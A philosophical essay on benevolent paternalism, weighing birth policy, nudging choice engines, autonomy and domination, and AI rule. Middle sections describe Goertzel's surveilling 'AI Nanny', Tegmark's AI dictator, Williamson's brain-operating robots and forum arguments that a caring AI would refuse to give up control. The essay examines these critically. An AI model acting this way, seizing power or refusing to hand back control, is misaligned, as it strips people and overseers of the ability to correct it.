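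If the government pays 30 for each birth, the first couple will have a child and the second won't. If it compels births, both will. So the argument supports paying parents for what they do for others, but it counts against compulsion, because officials can't see each couple's costs and a payment lets the couples with the highest costs say no. (Whether real payments raise births is a separate question.)

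The argument also depends on *e* being positive, which it may not be, because children need schools and roads and will add to carbon emissions. Conly herself argued in *One Child* (2016) that nobody has a right to more than one child, because population growth harms others. She argued that the state may enforce this limit with penalties such as fines, but not by forcing anyone to have an abortion. If the estimate of *e* changed sign, a planner's instructions could reverse within a generation.

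*After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, makes the most careful recent case that it is positive. About two-thirds of people now live in countries with too few births to keep the population stable. If that continues, the world's population will peak within decades and then fall for as long as birth rates stay too low. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Where child mortality is low, a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable. At 1.5, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and the fourth is about a quarter of the original size.

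Spears and Geruso want the world's population to stabilise. They think a shrinking population would leave fewer people to make discoveries and to share the cost of things that are expensive to create but cheap to copy, such as new medicines. They also argue that population decline would come too late to help much with climate change, because emissions have to fall well before the population does.

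In the book, Spears and Geruso defend reproductive freedom and reject forcing anyone to have a child or to forgo one. They argue for a society in which more people would choose to be parents because raising children would mean giving up less of everything else they value. They also doubt that governments can control birth rates by force, and the record of coercive birth planning gives some support to that doubt.

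### Whether possible people count

The calculation so far has left out the child. If the child's life would be good, perhaps the calculation should include its value too.

On the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so an extra happy life makes the world better. Suppose the child's life would be worth *w* = 500 units to the child. People as a whole, including the child, then gain whenever *b* + *e* + *w* > *c*. Having a child easily passes this test for both couples, and would pass it for almost any couple who could raise a happy child. A government that took this view would regard most decisions to remain childless as large losses and a payment of 30 as far too small.

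Person-affecting views avoid this result. Roughly, they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A child who never exists is not worse off, so the 500 units give nobody a reason to create the child. Most people who hold such a view still think it wrong to create someone whose life would be miserable. One of the hardest problems for the view is explaining why misery counts against creating a person when happiness doesn't count in favour.

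The total view has its own well-known problem, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each total 900 billion. A thousand billion people at 1 each, with lives barely worth living, total 1,000 billion, so the second world counts as better. Perfectionists have tried to avoid this conclusion by giving the best things in life, such as great art, priority over any quantity of lesser goods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is hard to believe, because seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque but can't be infinitely better. But if great goods get only finite extra weight, a large enough population with drab lives will still outweigh them.

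Some philosophers and economists, including Spears, have argued that population ethicists shouldn't reject a theory merely because it has this implication. Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it.

Parfit's other puzzle, the non-identity problem, applies to matchmaking and the timing of births. Suppose the city's system could introduce the resident to either of two men. With the first she would have a child whose life would go fairly well, at 60 units, and with the second a child whose life would go very well, at 80. If the system chooses the first man, it hasn't harmed the child at 60, who would not otherwise have existed. The same is true if it persuades her to wait eighteen months, since a different egg and sperm make a different child.

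This undermines a natural-sounding justification for Plato's breeding programme, that the rulers act for the children's sake. Rigging the lottery makes no child better off, because without the rigging other children would have been born. A planner who matches parents to improve the next generation therefore has to argue that the outcome is better even though it is better for no particular person.

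Many people still think it would be a mistake to choose the life at 60 when the life at 80 was just as easy to bring about, and this is a good reason to doubt the simplest person-affecting views. But that judgment compares two outcomes with the same number of people, so someone can accept it and still deny that an extra child would make the world better. The case for more births needs this further claim, which the non-identity problem doesn't establish.

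Accepting the total view doesn't settle who should decide. Spears and Geruso think that additional good lives make the world better, but they oppose coercion. To justify power over the resident's pregnancy by the value of the new life, a planner would also need to show that the resident has a duty to others to bear the child and that the state may enforce that duty, as defenders of conscription believe it may enforce military service.

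### A machine in charge

In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", because he feared that people might create dangerous technologies before they understood them. The Nanny would be smarter than humans, though not vastly so. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a large force of robots. Its tasks would be to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent anyone from building technology that could stop it from doing its work.

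Goertzel suggested several limits on the Nanny. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The rule about majorities would probably have prevented Plato's rigged lottery. It would give much less protection to a minority, such as people who want no children in a society where most people think they should have some.

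The physicist Max Tegmark describes a more complete version in *Life 3.0* (2017) as one of a dozen possible futures, without recommending it. His benevolent dictator is a superintelligent AI that has abolished poverty and disease. It divides the world into sectors for different tastes, including learning, art, religion and pleasure, and people may move between them. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch them and, if necessary, sedate them. Most people are glad to have the AI in charge. Others would like more say over their society but keep quiet because resistance would be hopeless, and some resent the AI's limits on how many children they may have.

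Tegmark's sectors are a good answer to Sunstein's complaint that bans treat everybody alike, since a capable enough machine could make a separate rule for each person. But they don't address the objection to having a dictator in the first place.

Contributors to internet forums about AI have argued for leaving such a system in charge permanently. People who each decide sensibly for themselves can still produce a result that nobody wants, as when every fishing crew catches what it can and the fish run out. Governments solve some of these problems, but their leaders gain power over everyone else and often use it badly. A wiser system whose only goal was to give people what they want could solve the rest. The old failures would return if it gave up control, so, they argue, a system that cared about people would refuse to do so.

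Such a system would need to know what people want. For this, forum writers often turn to coherent extrapolated volition, an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2004. It means roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky meant it as a way for an AI to find out which future humanity would choose, and that future might have no ruler. Using the idea to argue for permanent rule therefore assumes that people would choose to be ruled, which is what the AI was supposed to find out.

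All these arguments assume that the planner knows enough and means well. Plato's rulers know what goodness is, while Conly's officials need to know only which choices defeat people's own goals. A population planner needs a sound estimate of how children affect other people, and perhaps a correct theory of population ethics as well. To secure goodwill, Plato relies on abolishing private property and families among the rulers, Conly on elections, and Goertzel on goals that the machine resists changing.

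They need a third premise, that whoever has enough knowledge and goodwill has a right to rule. Conly avoids the issue by pointing out that everyone makes errors in reasoning, so no group has a claim to govern the rest. That reply wouldn't exclude a machine that didn't make those errors, and someone who accepted the rest of her argument would need another reason to keep it from governing. Medicine, Plato's own comparison, may supply one. Dworkin observes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that competent patients have an absolute right to decide about their treatment, even when their decisions are bad for their health.

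## The case for making one's own choices

Patients have a right to refuse good treatment. This right is hard to explain if choosing matters only as a way to get the best result, because a patient with an excellent doctor would then have nothing to gain by choosing. Some philosophers think that guidance can harm people even when every recommendation is right. If so, a machine that never made mistakes could still do harm by directing people's lives.

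### Mill, Kant and Tocqueville

Mill defended liberty partly on the ground that people know their own circumstances best. *On Liberty* also gives three reasons not to follow custom blindly. The custom may rest on too little experience, or on a misreading of it. It may be sound in general but wrong for a particular person. And even if it suits them, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of their distinctively human abilities. Mill thought that people exercise judgment only when they make a choice, and that the "mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". A choice engine with enough data might overcome the first two problems, but not the third.

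That last claim is about psychology, and evidence could disprove it. Mill also made a claim about value. He admitted that someone might be guided along a good path without using judgment, but asked what "his comparative worth as a human being" would then be. He imagined human-shaped automatons that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange the people of his day for them.

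One of the two claims can be true without the other. If a pill restored everyone's judgment overnight, a woman could follow instructions for thirty years and remain as shrewd as ever. Anyone who thinks she would still have missed something important accepts Mill's claim about value.

Immanuel Kant objected to benevolent rule in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He described a government that cares for its people as a father cares for his children. Its subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgment about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because it would leave them with no rights. He thought that people disagree too much about happiness for any general law to rest on it, and that a state should instead make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*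 entry contrasts his despot, who treats citizens as children, with a patriotic ruler, who treats them as independent people able to determine their own happiness.

Kant objected to forcing people to do things in the name of their own happiness, so his argument has little force against a recommendation or a tax that serves other people. He thought subjects had to pay a fairly shared war tax even if they believed the war was unnecessary. If the city with falling births taxed its childless 29-year-old resident to support pensions, it wouldn't be telling her how to be happy.

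In a 1784 essay, Kant criticized people who willingly accept guidance. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and blamed it mostly on laziness and cowardice. It is convenient, he wrote, to have a book that understands for me, or "a doctor to judge my diet".

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician who had travelled in the United States, feared in *Democracy in America* that democracies might develop an "immense and tutelary power" that provided for people's security, managed their main concerns and arranged their pleasures. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this power would try to keep citizens "in perpetual childhood". It would be mild, and citizens would elect it, consoling themselves that they had chosen their own guardians.

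Tocqueville thought elections would reduce the harm without removing it, since people who had stopped running their own affairs would be poor judges of who should run the country. He also thought freedom might matter more in small things than in great ones. A harsh law that applies a few times in a lifetime can provoke resistance, but people who are directed in small matters every day gradually stop using their own will. This was a prediction, and he said that history offered no example of such a government.

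### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Brendan McCord's essay for the Cosmos Institute applies these older arguments to Sunstein's choice engines. McCord distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, which involves deciding what to want. A woman who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car than she would have found on her own. But if she never weighed safety against price, she has gained agency without developing her own standards. A single purchase hardly matters. McCord worries that after ten years of such decisions, she will still be free to opt out but will no longer have the judgment to do it well.

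Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. Someone must then decide which of a person's choices reflect bias and which reflect her preferences. McCord argues that the engine will necessarily make that decision, so the system ends up constructing "what she really wants". He calls this shift "constitutional drift". It gets harder to detect over time because earlier recommendations will have shaped her preferences, which makes her agreement with the engine weaker evidence that the engine is right.

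"Necessarily" is too strong, because someone who gives a laptop-shopping tool her own requirements has set much of the standard herself. McCord's worry is more serious when software has to interpret behaviour. Suppose the 29-year-old once said she wanted two children and still hasn't booked a clinic appointment. If the system records this as procrastination rather than doubt, it will treat every further delay as more of the same bias, and she will have no way to show by her behaviour that she has changed her mind. At the least, the system should ask her and accept her answer.

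Parents, friends and advertisers also shape what people want, so influence alone can't be the objection. McCord worries more specifically about a feedback loop. The better an engine's record, the more sensible it is to defer to it, but people who defer get less practice at deciding, which widens the gap between the engine's judgment and their own. He adds that people with strong habits of deliberation will use engines as tools while others hand over their judgment, which will increase an existing inequality.

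Sunstein might answer that no choice is free of influence, because something has to be the default and someone has to decide the order of the options. The philosopher Philipp Koralus accepts that some defaults are unavoidable but denies that this makes deliberate steering unavoidable. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), he points out that many old cities acquired their layout without a planner. The options people face can likewise develop without anyone arranging them to produce a particular choice.

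### Steering that changes with the person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for a kind of steering that printed labels can't do. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) is about software that guides people's decisions rather than making them. The software finds correlations in large data sets that nobody would otherwise notice, and uses them to shape the information people see when they choose. According to the paper's abstract, the aim is to channel their attention and decisions "in directions preferred by the 'choice architect'".

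A hypernudge is closer to a system of nudges that keeps changing in response to what a person does than to a warning on a cigarette packet, which is the same every day. If the resident ignores a message about age and fertility but opens one about family flats, the next message will be about flats, and it may arrive on the evening when she usually reads such messages.

People can learn to resist a fixed nudge, such as sweets beside the till, because they know why it is there. It is much harder to learn how a system works if it changes whenever they respond to it, and this matters for Mill's argument. In *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, Simion (2025) cites health apps that recommend diets without clear reasons and learning platforms that set the order and pace of lessons. Simion argues that autonomy requires time to question a desire before acting on it, and that instant feedback takes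 this time away. That is plausible for phone notifications, but the article does not measure the effect. Designers could also use the same software to slow people down, for instance by holding a large purchase for a day.

Personalized steering is also harder for the public to judge. When everyone sees the same warning about sugar, people can argue about it and vote against the officials responsible, but Koralus observes that if only some people see it, they lack the shared experience needed to object together. Personalized rules might suit each citizen better than the network of small, uniform rules Tocqueville imagined, but they would make it harder for citizens to discover what their government was doing.

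Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that showed its owner gruesome warnings, and concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only under central control. He overlooks people who want help with self-control. Some households in Allcott and Kessler's experiment, for example, would have paid to keep getting the energy letters.

### Learning from many separate choices

Koralus's larger argument is about how societies learn. In science and in markets, many people try things, see what happens and adjust, without anyone deciding the right answer for everyone. Koralus thinks this ability to adapt is worth more than any particular result, because circumstances keep changing.

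Koralus uses pensions as an example. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, and it was sensible to accept it without much thought. When these schemes became less common, people had to plan for themselves, and Koralus suggests that the old arrangement had probably left them less able to do so. Employers now enrol workers by default in funds that track the whole stock market. This may be good for most of them today, but some economists worry that too much passive investment could make the financial system less stable. Koralus doesn't predict a crisis, but he wants people who design defaults to ask how well savers will cope if the default stops working.

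Suppose that, on some kind of decision, people choosing independently are right 70 per cent of the time, while an engine that gives everyone the same answer is right 90 per cent of the time. On average, people do better with the engine. But whenever it is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake, and nobody tries the alternative that would have revealed the error. Mill made the same point when he defended "experiments of living". A central engine could learn more by deliberately giving people different advice and comparing the results, but those people would then be subjects in somebody else's experiments. Koralus also thinks that letting a central system revise its own model of the world and its own values would weaken democratic control still further.

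Koralus proposes AI that behaves more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the important questions but doesn't push them towards his own view. He defines the goal as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering any of the relevant questions, though she doesn't have to consider them all. For example, someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat whatever is in front of her, because she would probably make the same choice after long reflection.

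Koralus argues that a nudge threatens autonomy when it pushes someone out of such an equilibrium. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from a delivery app. Left alone, he would pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, the same choice he would make after careful thought. A banner showing the most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders that instead. The banner leads him to choose for a reason he would reject on reflection, even though it takes no option away.

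Questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks the resident about her age but never about her earnings nudges her just as a one-sided chart would. Koralus admits that a manipulator can look like a philosopher. As safeguards, he says the system must itself seek the truth, and users must own it, control it and be able to choose among competing systems. So the tutor is a real alternative to a choice engine only if the city can't write the tutor's questions.

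### Help from something much stronger

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against letting a powerful AI run people's lives, although some forum writers use his idea of coherent extrapolated volition to argue for permanent rule by AI. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he wrote that strong help might be so effective that the outcome no longer depended on a person's own choices, or that people might trust it so completely that they stopped making an effort. He compared the second danger to growing up with a huge trust fund, but noted that not every child with too much help turns out badly.

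He explained the first danger with an example about money. An AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 and wants him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250. He seems to have earned 99.975 per cent of the total himself. But had the AI predicted that he would do nothing, it would have given him the full million. If his earnings are *e*, the two policies produce these totals:

Topping up: max($1,000,000, *e*)

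A flat gift: $1,000,000 + *e*

Under the first policy, earnings up to a million dollars don't change how much he ends up with, while under the second, every dollar he earns adds a dollar. The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but it leaves him with more influence over his own future.

Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could make the world safer by improving its rules and then leave people alone. The rules would be stable and understandable, so people could plan around them as aeroplane designers plan around gravity. He offered this only as a minimum that other proposals should match. One reader objected that the improved rules might have to be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, and people would again depend on a mind they couldn't predict.

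Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) shows a version of the future Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Robots called humanoids have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over people's work and forbid anything that might cause an injury. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them content. At the end, the main character, Underhill, fears the operation and insists he is happy, and he sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

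Much of the horror that many readers will feel at this comes from the bans and the surgery. A defender of benevolent machines could say that the humanoids' designer gave them too narrow a goal. A better test is to imagine humanoids that forbid nothing and operate on nobody. Underhill may work or cook if he likes, but they will always do it better, and they will do anything he leaves undone. He has all his options, yet hardly anything depends on what he does. This version keeps the loss that Yudkowsky described, though it seems less terrible than the original.

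### Doctors, defaults and attention

Critics of AI guidance need to explain why it is worse than the help people already accept. Someone who follows a doctor's advice about diet isn't behaving like a child, although Kant thought so. She may have used good judgment in choosing the doctor, describing her symptoms and deciding which side effects she would accept. Sunstein would add that good defaults save her attention for what she cares about more.

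Koralus agrees that weighing every choice would overwhelm people. Mill partly agreed. He thought other people's experience was evidence that deserved some deference, and that it was better to follow custom intelligently than mechanically. By that standard, a woman exercises judgment if she reads the explanation for a recommendation engine's list of cars, notices that it doesn't account for her commute, and accepts the second car on the list.

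Delegation to a doctor is also limited, since the doctor deals with one part of life, usually for a short time, and the patient manages the rest. A pension default that frees a woman's evenings for painting is a clear gain. But if another engine chooses her subjects and a third arranges her friendships, she has no decisions left to use the saved attention on. Sunstein's defence therefore works well for each engine taken separately, but it doesn't justify engines for everything, because it depends on the person still making her own decisions in some part of life.

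Yudkowsky's essay suggests one way to decide which tasks to leave to machines. He wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did, but he would care whether he earned a million dollars or was given it. People can reasonably hand over a task entirely when they care only about the result. Which tasks they value doing themselves varies from person to person. A keen cook may want a machine to help with dinner, while a tired parent may want it to do all the cooking.

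### Which choices build judgment

People learn most from decisions that they make often and whose results they see soon enough to try something different. Choosing a pension fund gives people little useful practice, because few do it more than a handful of times and the result arrives decades later. Organising a week's work gives them much better practice.

Deciding whether to have a child gives little practice of this kind, because most people face the decision only a few times and never find out how the other choice would have turned out. The claim that judgment improves with use is therefore only a weak reason for the resident to make this decision without expert guidance. The claim about value is a much stronger reason. People partly discover what they care about by making hard decisions, as Koralus notes, and this decision will determine much of what she does for the next twenty years.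 If she has a child because a system calculated that she would be glad of it, the system may well be right, but she will have begun one of the largest commitments of her life without working out for herself why she wanted it. Information about age or money can help her work this out, but a recommendation given before she has done so may stop her from trying.

Mill and Tocqueville both accepted that adults should direct the young, so their arguments apply differently to children's learning. Mill limited his argument to people whose faculties had matured. Tocqueville objected that the tutelary power he described, unlike a parent, never prepares anyone to manage without it. Direction at school therefore needs an end point, and a good test of an AI tutor is what pupils can do once they stop using it. Who picks the next algebra problem probably matters much less than who solves it and whether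 pupils ever have to notice for themselves that they haven't understood something.

Daily routine is the hardest case. Each choice seems trivial, and Koralus's example of the well-stocked fridge shows why a sensible person doesn't deliberate over every one. Yet people make these choices most often and get the quickest feedback on them, and Tocqueville thought that control over them did the most damage. Koralus and Tocqueville can both be right. The owner of the fridge chose what to put in it and can change her mind next week, so when she eats without thinking she relies on her own earlier judgment. Someone whose app sets her meals, bedtime and exercise from the start has no such judgment to rely on. She could get most of the convenience with less of the risk by planning the routine herself and using the app to keep to it.

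### What it costs to stay in practice

How much people lose by deferring to machines depends partly on how fast their judgment declines when they don't use it. McCord cites early studies of students, programmers and other users of AI tools, but schoolwork and programming are quite different from decisions about how to live. To show a decline in that kind of judgment, researchers would have to compare how well people made such decisions without help before and after a long period of guidance.

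Even a steep decline in a person's ability to make decisions might not justify refusing guidance. Suppose a woman makes 100 decisions a year and gets 80 of them right by herself, while an engine would get 85 right. If she chooses for herself, she makes 5 fewer good decisions a year, or 50 fewer over ten years. Suppose also that ten years of deferring to the engine would reduce her own score to 60. If the engine then disappeared, she would make 20 fewer good decisions a year than if she had stayed in practice. The engine would have to be gone for two and a half years before these losses equaled the 50 good decisions she gained by deferring, and longer if she could relearn quickly.

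She may not need to practise on everything. If making a fifth of the decisions herself is enough to keep her score at 80, she makes only one fewer good decision a year, or 10 fewer over the decade, and would make up for them within six months of losing the engine. The practice is worth more if her own judgment also helps her notice when an engine has started to serve someone else, as McCord expects. If only results matter, then, the risk of decline is a reason to practise regularly but not to give up guidance. Anyone who wants people to make most of their own choices has to rely on Mill's claim about value.

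People disagree about that claim. In *local ordinances of fun*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor called SarahC liked the idea of living by one's own strength because helplessness and lack of skill are so demoralising. Another, Alicorn, didn't find it appealing and objected to anyone enforcing it. A government that banned choice engines to protect people's judgment would itself be paternalistic. The resident can choose to make her own decisions because she thinks her life will go better that way, without concluding that the city should make her neighbour do the same.

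## The case against unaccountable power, even when it is kind

A person who doesn't care about making her own choices, and who believes a machine would make them well, can still object to the machine's power over her. If it can do what it likes with her, she depends on its kindness. Some philosophers think this dependence wrongs her even if the machine is always kind. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this idea, traces it to the Roman republic.

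### The slave of a kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a group of slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone. The law allows him to whip them for fun, but he doesn't. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which some people find very hard to accept. Pettit told Persuasion, an online magazine, that the Romans thought a free person was someone without a boss. By that standard, the slaves are not free, however kind their master is.

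In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference with another's choice as removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks with his permission. Writers in this tradition call such power "arbitrary", by which Pettit means only that it is unchecked, so someone can hold arbitrary power and use it fairly.

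Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as managing their own affairs or moving house. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this is a worry about mere possibilities. Pettit answers that it is easy to confuse power that someone might gain with power that someone already has. A group of strangers might one day organise to rob a man, but until they do, nobody has that power over him, and he should worry only as much as the risk deserves. The slaves' master already has power over them, and that is a fact about their lives today, however unlikely he is to use it.

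That answers the objection that domination is imaginary, but it doesn't prove that an unused power is bad in itself. To support that claim, Pettit relies on people's intuitions about the slaves. A reader who believes slavery is bad only because of the whippings, the sales and the chance of them has no reason to change her mind.

### A manager that never overrules anyone

Suppose the city with falling births gives its AI system the final say over housing, clinic appointments and benefits. In five years the system has approved every request from the 29-year-old resident, including her request to cancel a fertility appointment, and has otherwise only informed and recommended. But it could have refused any of her requests, and no official or court could have reversed the refusal. On Pettit's account the system still dominates her, because she keeps her flat only as long as the system allows it.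 She may start answering its messages about children more politely than she otherwise would, but it would dominate her even if she never found out what it could do.

Whether the machine itself dominates her depends on whether it is an agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He uses this definition to include states and companies, and a capable AI manager would also fit it. If the machine is only a tool, whoever can change its instructions, perhaps the mayor or the company that built it, dominates her.

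Kolodny objects to subordination, which means standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks a collective body such as a state can't be anyone's superior, although the officials who run it can. By the same reasoning, a machine couldn't be anyone's superior either.

Goodwill can also end subordination in Kolodny's sense, as Pettit shows with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed and regretted having this power, he would not be subordinating her. For Pettit, she would remain dominated until the law changed. The objection to a kind machine therefore depends on something like Pettit's theory. On Kolodny's theory, a benevolent AI with no people behind it might subordinate nobody, though he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own way.

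### Being right and being in charge

Plato compared rulers to doctors, but David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and expertise is a tempting one. Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing what should be done to having the right to rule.

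He tests the step from knowledge to authority with religion. If Catholic doctrine were true and knowledge gave people authority, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone who sincerely doubts the doctrine. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), he added that the argument is no stronger if economists replace Catholics. Replacing them with a machine would not strengthen it either.

Estlund argues instead that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. It need not be acceptable to people who think their race should rule others. He suspects that no claim that some people know best would pass this test. But he also thinks the quality of decisions matters. Choosing between two laws by tossing a coin would be perfectly fair, since everyone would equally lack influence, but hardly anyone would accept it.

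Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must hold a convicted prisoner even if the verdict is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. In his view, democracy makes better decisions than chance would, and better ones than any other method that all reasonable people could accept, even if some expert would do better.

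The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and without knowing better. In *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed that they do and that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" is enough to make a boss legitimate. Caplan then suggested, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, that Estlund's test comes close to assuming the case for democracy. This criticism is more serious because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a defender of machine rule could say that it is unreasonable to reject a system with a perfect record.

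A perfect record would help justify a machine's authority only where people agree on what success is. A machine could prove that it forecasts demand for school places better than any official, but it couldn't prove in the same way that a resident's life would be better with a child, because people who disagree about that also disagree about what would count as evidence.

Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role than Estlund does. Roughly, he thought that one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first than by using her own judgment. A good enough machine could meet that condition for tax returns. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and having a child is a strong candidate.

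### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

A government may adopt an algorithm because it gives better answers, and find later that nobody can explain them. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, calls government organised around such systems "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) focuses on opacity rather than the familiar worry about secret data collection. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, because legitimate decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and this reliance leaves less room for both.

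Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products share a shelf. This wastes less, and the workers understand the purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. Danaher fears that public administration could become like the warehouse. Since governments coerce people, he thinks citizens need more than a general assurance that a system works. A taxpayer selected for an audit should be able to examine the factors that led to it, though she needn't understand every line of code.

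This is hard to arrange because companies and governments keep many systems secret, and machine-learning programs form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. New programs also run on top of old ones, so the result may depend on how dozens of them interact.

Danaher doesn't recommend scrapping algorithmic decision systems. They can find tax fraud that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review would restore public understanding, because citizens and judges would have to trust the few experts able to interpret the system, and the algocracy would become rule by experts. Giving every citizen a personal AI to explain the government's AI has a similar weakness, because citizens would have to trust the personal AI too.

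*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* criticises Danaher for treating opacity as the root problem. It argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads officials to fail in their duties to the public or violate people's rights. This correction is useful because people can't see into a caseworker's mind either, and they accept her hunches partly because they can appeal. If the resident could challenge a refusal of housing and get it reversed, she might not need to know how the software worked, but she would still need to know roughly why it refused her in order to challenge the decision.

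To hold someone responsible for a decision, a person has to know that somebody made one. *Governing by Nudging* (Bresciani and Zullo, 2026) argues that citizens are less likely to notice a nudge than a fine. Even someone who notices an odd feature of a form may not be able to tell whether it is deliberate. So some of the gentlest ways of directing people are among the hardest to hold anyone responsible for.

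### When the state no longer needs its people

Laws that let citizens challenge and dismiss their rulers work only if the rulers obey them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their people partly because they needed them to do the work, pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army. This dependence gave citizens a less visible means of control than voting. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

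Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their people, because they can do without much taxation and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have a similar effect in many more countries. Even dictators have needed police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not face that risk, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began.

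Residents have less leverage over a city government when less of its revenue comes from taxes on their work. Suppose these taxes provide 80 per cent of the revenue and all residents pay about the same. If a tenth of them leave in protest, the city loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies come to provide 90 per cent and residents only 10, the same protest costs the city 1 per cent, and it no longer has to provide services for the people who left.

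People can lose their influence over the state without any machine disobeying orders or seizing power. At first, the state might look kinder, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to draft and interpret the laws. Sharing out the wealth would not restore people's influence, because they would be living on payments from a government that no longer depended on them.

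The city pesters its 29-year-old resident because it expects to need her child's taxes. That need also gives people her age bargaining power, since the city has to offer childcare and larger flats to get the births it wants. A city funded by taxes from AI companies might leave her in peace, but it would also have less reason to pay for the childcare.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this style of forecast too mechanical. Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another, such as companies that grow richer by replacing workers and then lobby for laws that let them replace more. Jedlička objects that they leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps set off by the mere expectation of powerful AI, and therefore many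 more possible futures.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to be difficult because the companies and governments that gain from AI can use their influence to weaken it. Jedlička's criticism makes the outcome look less certain without disproving that governments listen less to people they don't need. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because strikes and tax revolts work only while the state still needs workers and taxpayers. Decline isn't inevitable in oil states either. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it.

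Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They also propose faster democratic procedures and AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

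### Whether an aligned machine dominates anyone

A defender of benevolent machines can reply with Pettit's own account in *Republicanism* (1997), which holds that interference is not arbitrary if it is forced to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. Suppose the city's AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what citizens judge to be good for them. If it tracks their interests more closely than any parliament has, its power would seem less arbitrary than a parliament's.

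This reply is weak because Nora cannot force Torvald to follow her interests, even if he follows them perfectly. On Pettit's view, citizens under a powerful manager are free only if they themselves can make it follow their interests. They must be able to find out when it fails to do so, and then correct or dismiss it.

The defender's better answer is that Torvald could change his mind, whereas engineers might build a machine that can't. If they could guarantee that nobody could ever turn the machine against people, it would hardly have a power to interfere at will, and much of the fear that Pettit describes would be misplaced.

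Somebody chose the machine's goals. If the developers can still edit them, the developers hold the power. If nobody can, citizens cannot correct them either, and the goal of doing "what is good for citizens" leaves the machine a great deal to decide, such as how much a resident's wishes count against a pensioner's. Fixed good intentions would protect people from cruelty but would not give them a say in these decisions.

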